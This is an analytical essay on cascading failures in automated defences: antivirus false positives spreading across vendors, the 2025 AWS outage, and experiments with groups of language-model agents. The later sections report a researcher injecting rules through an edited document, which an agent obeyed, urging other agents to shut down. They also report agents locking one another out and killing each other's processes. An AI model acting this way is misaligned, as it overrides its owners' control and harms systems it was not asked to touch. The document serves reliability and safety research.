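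Shared blocklists do something similar for internet addresses and websites. An organisation publishes a list of addresses it considers malicious, and subscribers' firewalls download each new version and block traffic to the addresses on it. If the organisation lists a payroll company's server by mistake, all the subscribers lose contact with the company at about the same time. This common-cause failure becomes an interaction cascade if the organisation counts its subscribers' blocks as fresh evidence against the address, because the blocks that the listing caused then keep the address on the list.

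A few sources can also produce most of the errors. *DomainHarvester* (2024), which presents a method for finding trustworthy websites, examined VirusTotal's results and attributed most of the false positives to three engines. When a single flag was enough to class a website as malicious, more than 80% of the false positives were sites that only those three engines had flagged. A company that blocked websites on one flag would therefore import mainly the mistakes of three vendors. It could avoid most of them by ignoring those three engines unless an engine outside the three also flagged the site.

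### Kaspersky's test with clean files

In 2009 a German computer magazine tested how readily antivirus vendors copied one another's detections. It created a harmless file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab to flag it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 engines there flagged the file. Kaspersky then repeated the experiment with more files and described both tests in *On the way to better testing*, on its research blog Securelist.

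Kaspersky's researchers created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over the next few days. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten of those files, and as many as 14 companies were doing so. Kaspersky presented the result to journalists in Moscow in January 2010.

The figure of 14 is a maximum. *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), published on WeLiveSecurity, the blog of Kaspersky's rival ESET, pointed out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. A vendor that copied every Kaspersky verdict would have flagged all ten. Kaspersky conceded that some engines had probably reacted to the files under their own aggressive rules. The test also included ten files without fake detections, which could serve as a comparison, but Kaspersky's article does not report how many flags they received.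 Without that number, nobody can separate copying from ordinary false positives.

Vendors' differing rules limited the spread. Some vendors copied little, and ESET said it had flagged none of the files. The spread also took days, which would have given a person time to withdraw the first detection. Nobody lost a working program, because the files had no use.

Vendors had a commercial reason to copy each other's detections. Magazines often compared antivirus products by running them on hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check by hand. According to Kaspersky, testers classified many of the files partly by whether several engines flagged them. A vendor that correctly left a clean file alone could lose marks for missing malware, so copying a wrong verdict could raise a vendor's score if enough others had copied it too. Kaspersky admitted that its rivals' results had influenced some of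 its own detections.

At least one tester was more careful. For its *File Detection Test August 2010* (2010), the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives used data that security companies shared about current malware. It reported that some of these sources seemed to be "poisoned" with clean files, which it removed from the test.

Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and David Harley of ESET later published a joint statement, *Cascading false positives*, on Securelist. They did not blame VirusTotal, whose operators had never endorsed using it to validate samples. They wanted magazines to run smaller tests on validated files and to observe what each product did when a file ran.

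Boris Sharov, head of another Russian vendor, Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar experiment. Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory two clean files it had slightly modified and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at first, and a week later half of the products did, although Dr.Web had never flagged the files itself. The first seven detections were probably ordinary mistakes, which suggests that a false positive can spread without anyone planting it. However, Sharov was describing his competitors' failings more than three years after the test.

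Sharov's remedy was to check every new detection against an allowlist, a large collection of known clean files. He acknowledged that no company could collect every clean file, and that programs nobody had seen before were a frequent source of false positives.

### Doctored copies of real programs

A vendor that trusts its rivals' data also gives outsiders a way to make its product act against harmless files. In August 2015, Reuters' *Ex-Employees Say Antivirus Giant Faked Malware to Damage Rivals* reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky of tricking Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals into flagging harmless files. They said that this had gone on for more than ten years, most heavily between 2009 and 2013, and that the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying his software.

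According to the former employees, Kaspersky's engineers inserted malicious code into a copy of a common program and sent the copy anonymously to VirusTotal. Rival engines flagged the copy and might also flag the original if the two were similar enough.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running a secret campaign to cause false positives at other companies. It described the 2010 test as a single, publicly disclosed experiment with harmless files. Two weeks later, when Reuters asked about emails it had obtained, Kaspersky Lab repeated the denial and suggested the emails might not be genuine. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the best-documented attack, the one on Microsoft, and the accusation remains unproven.

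The attacks did happen, and Kaspersky was among the victims. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) explained how his company's products came to flag three legitimate programs in November 2012: the software for the Steam gaming service, a game centre from the Russian company Mail.ru, and the Chinese messaging program QQ. For several months beforehand, someone had submitted slightly modified copies of these programs through VirusTotal and similar channels. The copies contained malicious code, apparently placed where automatic systems would look for it, and Kaspersky's system judged them malicious and stored them in its database.

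Nothing went wrong until the makers of the real programs released updates. Kaspersky's system compared the new versions with its database, found the very similar doctored copies, and flagged the updates. The error had remained in the database until a harmless event triggered it, much like the unused code on Knight Capital's servers.

A second opinion would have done little to prevent this, although it kept the simulated traders from selling on false news. The doctored copies did contain malicious code, so another vendor that examined one carefully would have confirmed the detection. The engine made its mistake afterwards, when it treated a clean program as a variant of the doctored one. An allowlist of hashes would not have protected the updates either, because a new version of a program has a new hash.

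Microsoft had the same trouble in March 2013, when customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined code for a printer. Dennis Batchelder, who ran Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters that he needed about six hours to find the cause, a doctored copy of the printer code. Over the following months, his team found hundreds and then thousands of legitimate files that someone had altered in this way. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit and said the real weakness was that "our systems were based on trust".

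Human review limited the damage, but only after customers had noticed it. Security executives told Reuters that vendors catch many false positives after a small number of customers are affected, and that the problem had become much smaller by 2015. They attributed the improvement to companies relying less on competitors' verdicts and spending more on removing errors. AVG's former technology chief, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, said his company received about four waves of doctored files a year for around four years. The waves stopped in early 2013, after AVG added special filters and improved its engine. Kaspersky also changed its detection methods.

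Leading vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare findings, but they did not identify the attacker. Eugene Kaspersky recalled no breakthrough, and each company had to repair its own system.

### Do antivirus engines follow one another?

Tests with a handful of planted files cannot show how common copying is. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed measurement in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. They chose 14,423 Windows programs first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018, about half of which were flagged by at least one engine that day. They had VirusTotal rescan every file daily until the end of September 2019 and recorded how 65 engines labelled each one.

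Sixteen engines formed five groups whose members gave almost identical labels. The largest group had six engines, and for each pair in it, the sequences of daily labels nearly matched on 98% of the files. Zhu and colleagues traced some of the groups to common ownership or a shared engine, so agreement within a group does not necessarily mean that one company copies another. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus results, accounts for this by counting related products as one vote when they give the same answer.

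Zhu and colleagues used timing to look for influence between separate companies. If one engine changed its label for a file from harmless to malicious and a second did the same within seven days, they counted the second change as influenced by the first. Most engines influenced others more than others influenced them, but the reverse was true for 16 of the 65. Four in particular (AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit) often changed their labels shortly after many different engines had done so. No engine strongly influenced all the others.

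The order of two changes is weak evidence that one caused the other. Two vendors may have received the same new information, and an engine that changes labels often will follow others by chance. AegisLab changed labels most often, 359,221 times or about 25 times per file, followed by F-Secure. If AegisLab's changes had been spread evenly, it would have switched each file to malicious about once a month, and some of those switches would have fallen within a week of another engine's. AegisLab and F-Secure were both among the most "influenced" engines, so the method probably overstates how much they copied.

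*Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) is less cautious, summarising what is evidently this study as having determined that label copying is widespread in the antivirus industry. It also cites work by Mohaisen and Alrawi, who saw many engines follow a leading product and suspected copying or shared information. The timing data are consistent with widespread copying, and Kaspersky's test makes it more plausible, but they do not measure it directly.

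Zhu and colleagues also found that other engines were more likely to follow an existing "malicious" label than an existing "harmless" one, although both effects were weak. Engines that withdrew a detection tended to do so soon after others had. If this pattern reflects real influence, vendors that never flagged a clean file do little to correct those that did, and correction depends on a vendor publicly withdrawing its detection.

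Acting immediately on one engine's change is also risky because more than half of all changes reversed the next day. The table shows how often a file's overall verdict changed during the study, depending on how many engines had to flag it.

| Flags required | Always harmless | Always malicious | Verdict changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 49.0% | 41.6% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 48.6% | 3.1% |
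| 40 | 53.3% | 16.4% | 30.2% |

Requiring a second flag removed most of the instability. A security agent that quarantined files on a single flag would at some point have wrongly quarantined or released many of the files in the first row. But stable verdicts can still be wrong, particularly when engines make the same mistake independently.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with 80 harmless programs that they had obfuscated, meaning they scrambled the code to make it hard for people to read. Malware writers do this to hide their malware, and legitimate companies do it to protect their software. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the harmless programs, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. With these programs included, a user who wanted at least 95% of flagged files to be real malware had to require flags from about 45 to 55 engines, and would then have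 missed up to half of the malware. Nobody had planted a false detection. The engines seem to have shared a crude rule that scrambled code is suspicious, so their agreement was a common-cause failure that limits on copying could not have prevented.

### A language model that reads other scanners' verdicts

By 2026 language models were also weighing verdicts from several scanners. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular early that year, can install "skills", which are packages of written instructions and sometimes code for new tasks. Its public registry, ClawHub, runs three checks on each skill: a search for dangerous patterns in the code and text, a VirusTotal scan, and a scan by NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which partly relies on a language model. Another language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then reads the three results along with information about the skill's origin and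 gives a final verdict.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) examined 67,453 skills that had passed through this process. At least one of the three scanners had flagged 52.8% of them, but most of these had only one flag, and only 0.69% of the skills had flags from all three. If the registry had blocked every skill with at least one flag, it would have blocked more than half of its catalogue. Requiring two flags would have reduced that to about 10%.

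Of the skills that VirusTotal's results had marked as suspicious or malicious, the language model classed about 35% as clean, only 3% as malicious and the rest as suspicious. At ClawHub, a suspicious rating means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. This middle category limits the spread of false positives, because one scanner's flag need not lead to a block.

The model's independence does not prove that it was right. Koc and colleagues, who work for NVIDIA and the foundation behind OpenClaw, did not compare the model's verdicts with human judgements. People had confirmed some of the skills as malicious, but the published data leave those labels out. In Xiong and Zhang's study, two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and concluded that 69 deserved a closer look. After weighting the sample, Xiong and Zhang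 estimated that the scanners had caught between 22% and 61% of such skills, and found that a majority vote was not reliable either. Their sample came from only 276 skills whose files they could match exactly with an archive, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

Low agreement suggests that the scanners were not copying one another, but neither study followed the verdicts over time as Zhu and colleagues had done. The final model is harder to judge because SkillSpector had flagged 75% of the skills that the model called suspicious, and for 56% it was the only scanner to do so. The model may have deferred to SkillSpector, or, as Koc and colleagues warn, the two may have agreed because both use language models. Running the model on the same skills without SkillSpector's results would show how many of its verdicts depended on them.

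## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

In October 2025, automated systems inside Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers, storage and databases to other companies, made a fault worse over one night and morning. Kaspersky's planted detections, by contrast, took days to spread between several antivirus companies. The outage began in AWS's largest region, in northern Virginia, and lasted about 15 hours. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*, thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Signal, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop.

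The programs involved followed fixed rules to update addresses, manage servers and check whether machines were working. None was a security agent or a language model. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) is the most detailed source and covers the event minute by minute. The phases below overlap, and all times are Pacific.

| Phase | Time | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
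| Database service unreachable | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | 2 h 52 min | Engineers restored its address records |
| Server manager overloaded | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | 3 h 3 min | Engineers limited new work and restarted machines |
| Network settings delayed | 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | 5 h 8 min | Engineers reduced the load |
| Health checks removing working capacity | 5:30 to 9:36 a.m. | 4 h 6 min | Engineers switched off the automatic removals |
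| Limits on new machines eased | 11:23 a.m. to 1:50 p.m. | 2 h 27 min | Engineers lifted them gradually |

### Two copies of the same program

A program that needs DynamoDB, AWS's database service, first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. DNS returns the numeric addresses of load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. Software constantly updates these DNS records because load balancers fail and AWS adds new ones.

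One program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers each name should point to. Another, the DNS Enactor, applies the plans. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor in separate parts of the region so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

Suppose the first Enactor picks up plan 100. It checks that this plan is newer than the one in force and starts working through the names, but it is unusually slow. By the time it reaches DynamoDB's main name, the Planner has written plan 130 and a second Enactor has applied it everywhere. The first Enactor does not repeat its check, so it overwrites plan 130 with plan 100. The second Enactor has begun a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it just applied. It deletes plan 100, which is now in use, and this removes every address for DynamoDB's main name.

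This happened at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, though with different plan numbers. Programmers call such a fault a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which two programs act. Neither step would have done much harm alone. The late write would have left DynamoDB with an old list of addresses, many of which probably still worked, and the clean-up would have deleted only plans that were no longer in use.

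The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so the third copy could not fix them. Running three copies protects against the loss of one, but not against a flaw in their shared design. After Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave a public talk on the failure, Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) similarly concluded that technology for improving reliability had caused it.

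AWS's summary does not explain why the first Enactor was so slow. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* also asked whether an Enactor had fallen so far behind before and, if so, what AWS had done about it.

### Failures of services that needed the database

From 11:48 p.m., programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB through its main domain name. Many AWS services store their own data in DynamoDB. Some customers could not sign in to the AWS management website, and Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, could not create or update functions. This was a common-cause failure because all of these services needed the same missing address.

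One of these failures resembled a security false positive. AWS had moved its Support Center to another region, as planned, but invalid responses from a subsystem that holds account data caused the Support Center to turn away legitimate users. AWS had designed the Support Center to bypass the subsystem if its responses failed, but not if they were invalid. For almost three hours, customers couldn't open a support case about the outage.

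Engineers identified the DNS records as the source of the outage at 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the fault. By 1:15 they had made temporary fixes that reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed to finish the recovery. They had restored all the records by 2:25, and customers' connections recovered over the next 15 minutes as old copies of the empty record expired.

The Register, a technology news site, blamed the slow recovery on the departure of experienced staff. AWS's summary does not address that claim, but it acknowledges that engineers had no established procedure for the next stage of the outage.

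### An overload that outlasted its cause

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, which run on physical servers. A system called DropletWorkflow Manager (here, the server manager) keeps a lease on every physical server. The lease is a temporary claim that the manager renews by checking the server every few minutes. AWS cannot start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the database outage. Virtual machines already running kept working normally.

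When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the server manager tried to renew the expired leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue, so the server manager was running at full capacity but making no progress.

At 4:14, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the server manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again. Limits on requests still blocked many launches, and engineers didn't start easing the limits until 11:23.

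Recovery from the database fault had therefore caused a new failure. Few leases would have expired in a short outage, and the server manager could probably have renewed them. The long outage left it with far more work than it had ever needed to do at once.

### Metastable failure and retries

Researchers use the term "metastable failure" for an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes the idea with examples from Facebook. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, thought the paper overstated the idea's novelty, since people who work on control systems and health care already knew of similar problems.

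A common cause is the retry, in which a program sends its request again if it gets no answer within a set time. Retries usually help because most faults are brief, but they add work when a server has already fallen behind.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a server that can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives five. A client that has waited five seconds without an answer tries again, up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to five. The server recovered when its queue could hold only 35 requests, but when the queue could hold 150, it had still not recovered half an hour later, even though it had twice the capacity its clients needed.

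The waiting time explains the difference. A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, so clients give up on a request ten seconds before its answer is ready, and the server's work on it is wasted. Each new request turns into six attempts, so five new requests a second become 30 attempts a second, three times what the server can handle, and the queue stays full. A queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds. The server turns away more requests during the surge, but the clients it accepts get their answers in time and stop retrying.

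This overload can occur with a gain below one. Each request leads to at most five retries, so an attempt triggers on average five-sixths of another attempt, and every chain of retries ends. The server stays overloaded because new clients keep starting new chains. Security agents could likewise overwhelm a shared login service if new alerts arrive quickly enough, even if their reactions to each alert always die out.

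Huang, Magnusson and colleagues showed in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) that a system always recovers if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which the work can multiply. The simulated server had a capacity of 10 requests a second and its work could multiply sixfold, so the limit was about 1.7 requests a second. It was receiving three times as many. Operators knowingly accept the risk of exceeding this limit because keeping five-sixths of their machines idle would be very expensive.

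Below that level of safety, small differences can decide the outcome. Huang and colleagues cut the processing power of a real database's main server by 80% for ten seconds, and the database did not recover during the experiment. It did recover when the cut was 78% or lasted only nine seconds. An engineer who arrives slightly late may therefore face a much harder problem.

Huang and colleagues also searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least four of AWS's 15 major outages over the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they studied. They used their judgement where reports lacked detail. Companies publish reports mainly on serious outages, so the survey does not measure how common such failures are in general. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes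 them as rare but a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages.

The server manager's failure fits the definition of a metastable failure, although AWS called it "congestive collapse." The missing address record that triggered it was restored by 2:25 a.m., but the overload continued until engineers reduced the work almost two hours later. Engineers also had to shed load directly in more than half of the cases that Huang and colleagues studied.

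Isaacs and several of her colleagues worked at AWS. In May 2025, five months before the outage, they published their method for predicting such failures. By then they had simulated up to three interdependent services, but the October failure passed through more than three systems.

Servers that run language models can fail in the same way. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), one such server stayed overloaded for the full 12 minutes that researchers watched it after a burst of requests. New requests were arriving at only about 60% of its estimated capacity, but clients kept it overloaded by resending requests that had timed out. If many security agents sent their alerts to the same model during an attack, they could cause a similar burst.

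### Health checks that removed working machines

A virtual machine needs network settings before other machines can reach it. A system called Network Manager distributes these settings, and at 5:28 a.m. it had a backlog of changes that had built up while the server manager was stuck. From 6:21 the settings took longer to arrive. AWS could start new machines again, but many were unreachable at first.

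This disrupted the health checks in AWS's Network Load Balancer service. The service tests its own machines and the customers' machines behind them, and removes any that fail from the DNS records so that they receive no more traffic. That morning the health-check system brought new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the machines they tested were healthy. The system repeatedly removed machines after failed checks and put them back after successful ones.

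The constant changes increased the health-check system's workload and delayed its checks. The delays triggered failover, a larger protective step in which the service moves traffic out of an entire availability zone (a separate group of data centres). This took working capacity out of use, and applications without enough capacity elsewhere began to lose connections. The loss of capacity resembled the withdrawal of market makers in 2010, although here one company's software made all the removals.

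AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., 82 minutes after connection errors began. At 9:36 engineers disabled the automatic failovers. This returned all available healthy machines to service and ended the extra connection errors. AWS gives 2:09 p.m. as the end of the disruption, but that is when it turned automatic failover back on. Customers were better off without it for those four and a half hours, although a zone that really failed in that time would have stayed in service until a person noticed.

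*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) describes a similar incident at a large gaming platform. A program there kept a minimum number of servers awake and expected regular signals from each one. After several servers crashed, the others became overloaded and failed to send their signals. The program put them to sleep and woke replacements. But servers went to sleep faster than replacements woke, so each round left fewer servers to do the work, and the replacements were overloaded as soon as they started. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

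They attribute metastable failures in general to parts that disturb one another while each tries to restore normal conditions. For the gaming platform, they proposed waking the replacement and delaying the sleep command until the replacement is ready. If waking takes 60 seconds and the program checks for signals every 10 seconds, the delay must be more than 70 seconds. They proved that this rule works in a simplified model, where overload ends as soon as enough servers are awake, but they did not test it on the platform itself.

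### Removing machines that AWS could not replace

Other automated repairs relied on AWS being able to start new machines. From 7:04 a.m., failed health checks caused AWS to terminate machines that Lambda ran on. Lambda could not get enough replacements because launches were still impaired. Engineers slowed Lambda's background jobs to protect requests that needed an immediate answer, and the service did not have enough capacity again until 11:27.

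Redshift, a service for analysing large databases, had a similar problem. Some of its machines held login credentials that expired during the outage, so its software began replacing the machines. The replacements could not launch, which left the affected databases stuck partway through the change and unable to answer queries. At 6:45 engineers stopped more databases from getting stuck. They restored the last ones at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB's records were back.

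Removing a machine that may be faulty normally does little harm because AWS can replace it. It does more harm when the fault that makes machines look unhealthy also prevents AWS from replacing them. A security agent that revokes an employee's credential can cause the same problem if the employee has to get a new one from a login service that may itself be down.

### Which failures came from automation reacting to automation

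Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* concluded that automation had caused the outage and made recovery harder, and asked what would happen when AI agents amplified problems in the same way. Both conclusions fit AWS's account, but much of the damage came from ordinary dependencies between services.

In the first phase, two copies of the Enactor interfered with each other once, and the rest of the harm came from services that could not reach DynamoDB. The interference did not spread because no Enactor could do anything afterwards. The delays in network settings came mainly from a backlog. AWS's call-centre service failed a second time because it relied on Lambda and the load balancers.

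The server manager collapsed in a feedback loop that was mostly internal, as its unfinished work created more work. The health checks are the clearest example of a cascade between systems. One automated system put machines into service too early, another removed healthy capacity, and the removals slowed the checks, which led to more removals. Lambda's terminations spread the cascade to another service. AWS did not publish how many removals each failed check led to, so nobody outside the company can calculate the loop's gain.

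Without the health-check cascade, customers would still have lost DynamoDB for almost three hours and had trouble starting new machines until mid-morning. But they would have avoided most of the connection errors after 5:30 a.m. and probably much of Lambda's second failure.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) confuses these mechanisms by listing the DynamoDB race condition as an example of retries amplifying a failure. The race condition was a timing fault, and the self-sustaining overload came later, in the server manager. The paper also reports that 141 AWS services were affected, but that count may be unreliable, because the same passage gives the length of a 2022 Slack outage as 73.53 hours, exactly the figure that Huang and colleagues list for a 2021 IBM outage.

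### What Amazon changed

AWS switched off the DNS Planner and Enactor worldwide. Before turning them back on, it planned to fix the race condition and add protections against applying incorrect plans. These changes should prevent the same race condition from recurring, but another fault could make DynamoDB unreachable for just as long.

Two other changes address the overload. AWS was adding to its existing tests of operation at scale by building tests of how the server manager recovers from a large loss of leases. It also planned to make the system that distributes network settings limit new work based on the length of its queue. Engineers had to impose such limits by hand in October.

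AWS was adding a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. A similar limit could cap how many machines a security agent may isolate in an hour. The limit works even if the software cannot detect that its checks are wrong, as the health-check system could not. But if the machines really are broken, the limit keeps some of them in service for longer. It also applies to each load balancer separately, so many load balancers reacting to the same false signal could each stay within their limits and still remove a great deal of capacity together.

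## Evidence on language-model security agents acting together

The programs behind the AWS outage followed fixed rules, and one company owned them all. Language-model security agents act less predictably, and neighbouring agents often belong to different companies. Researchers have begun to observe groups of language-model agents in shared environments, but most of those agents ran errands or wrote software. One 2025 experiment put several language models in charge of a simulated network, but it used small models that newer ones have since replaced.

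### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, the open-source software whose skills Koc and colleagues examined. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and broad freedom to run commands. Four ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents talked with people and one another on two Discord servers. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

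The study shows that certain failures can happen, but not how often. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and in most of the eleven failures a person misled a single agent. For example, one email server stopped working because a researcher kept sending it large attachments. Only a few cases involved agents affecting one another.

In one of these, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a short novel. Flux also created a scheduled task to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. Each message triggered exactly one reply, so the exchange had a gain of one and neither grew nor died out. If three agents had each answered every message from the other two, each message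 would have triggered two replies, and the tenth round of replies would have contained more than a thousand messages.

The researchers designed this test after their own false alarm. Two agents had seemed to be stuck in a loop, and their owner shut Flux down. It then emerged that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

In another test, Flux mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself, and posted its source code there to compare the two. It ended the conversation on its own after about six minutes. The same confusion could do more damage in a security agent, which might treat its own earlier block of an address as another agent's evidence that the address was malicious.

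Agents also passed warnings to each other. A researcher separately asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to check their email, each posted a summary of its recent activity in a shared channel. Doug then told Mira that the request was an attempt to manipulate them, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. Nobody had told them to discuss the requests. The researcher was in fact probing them, so the warning improved Mira's behaviour. But Mira accepted it within a few messages, and a mistaken warning might have spread just as easily.

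In a further test, agreement between the same two agents was weaker evidence than it seemed. A researcher emailed both of them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both correctly rejected the claim and asked the owner to confirm it on Discord, but an impostor who controlled that account would have answered. The agents cited each other's verdict as useful redundancy, although both relied on the same account.

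One agent, Ash, also passed on an attacker's instructions. A researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document, then edited the document. Ash obeyed the new rules, which included trying to make other agents shut down, and shared a link to the document with another agent without being asked. A different researcher tried to make an agent broadcast a disguised message telling other agents to leak their identifiers, but the agent refused.

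### Agents that locked one another out

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict more like one security agents might have. The company gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a shared machine and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at the start. Anthropic watched for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model it tested.

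All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the other agents' processes, and they disabled accounts or removed access rights. Security agents use the same measures against intruders. The conflict actually arose because the three instructions were incompatible. Each agent saw only that something kept undoing its work, which an intruder can also do.

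The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, the most capable model compared, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often after the agents had left one another notes explaining their instructions. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end. But Mythos-class models also often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, and agents at different companies may have nowhere to leave notes for one another.

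In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Many of them independently came up with the same tactic, a program that requested a slot 30 times a second. Each request was reasonable for the agent that sent it, as retries usually are, but in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000. A single program at that rate makes 108,000 requests an hour, so about 22 of them could send that many in an hour.

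Pooling information didn't reliably help either. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were spread among individual members. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups of other Claude models in only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Kott's defensive agents would pool their data until they reached a consistent conclusion. If three of them saw the same odd traffic and only the fourth knew that the server was under maintenance, they might well decide to cut the server off after a similar discussion.

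These are a company's tests of its own models, and none of the agents was defending anything. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, found very few such tests in the reports that AI companies publish about new models, even though groups of agents had recently coordinated in ways their developers had not authorised.

### Ten judges who count as fewer

The simulated trading agents sold in response to the same false headline whichever model they followed. Researchers have measured this kind of shared error more precisely in panels of language models that judge the same cases.

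Suppose *N* judges are about equally accurate, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, one judge's mistake tells us nothing about whether another has made it too. If ρ is 1, they all make exactly the same mistakes. Averaging *N* independent judges divides the random variation in their errors by *N*. Correlation weakens this effect, and the variation shrinks only as much as it would with a smaller number of independent judges:

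*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with ρ = 0.68 are therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because this number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 here.

The measured correlations are lower than in this example, but still high enough to matter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten models on choosing the better of two answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt on checking labels for products sold online.

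| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.13 to 0.28, depending on the judges and data | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. When the nine models agreed on an answer, it was right 91% of the time, but a unanimous answer from independent judges would almost always have been right.

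Some of this correlation arises because the judges all tend to get difficult questions wrong, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. But when he accounted for difficulty, it explained less than half of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

The studies disagree about how much a mixture of models helps. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, and the panel outperformed each of its members. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Its two judges that differed only in training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Different models are therefore better than copies of one model, but a company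 that buys agents from ten vendors should not expect ten independent opinions.

None of these studies used security alerts, so the correlation between security agents' errors is unknown. A correlation like Kohli's would have a large effect. Suppose two agents each wrongly flag 5% of harmless files. If their errors were independent, both would flag the same file 0.25% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, both would do so 2.1% of the time, more than eight times as often. Once one agent had flagged a harmless file, the other would also flag it 42% of the time instead of 5%.

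So a rule that waits for a second agent before quarantining a file would still reduce false positives, but by much less than its designer might expect. Shared errors also raise the gain when agents react to one another, because an agent that checks a mistaken warning against the evidence itself is more likely to make the same mistake, act on the warning and pass it on. The formula does not cover agents that read one another's verdicts before reaching their own, which could make their errors even more alike.

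### Several defenders on one simulated network

Researchers in automated cyber defence often use the CAGE Challenges, a series of contests in which programs defend a simulated network. The fourth challenge has five defenders, each guarding its own part of the network. According to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), every subnetwork has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, and the layout changes between runs. An attacker starts in a contractor's network and tries to spread, while simulated users work and occasionally fall for phishing messages.

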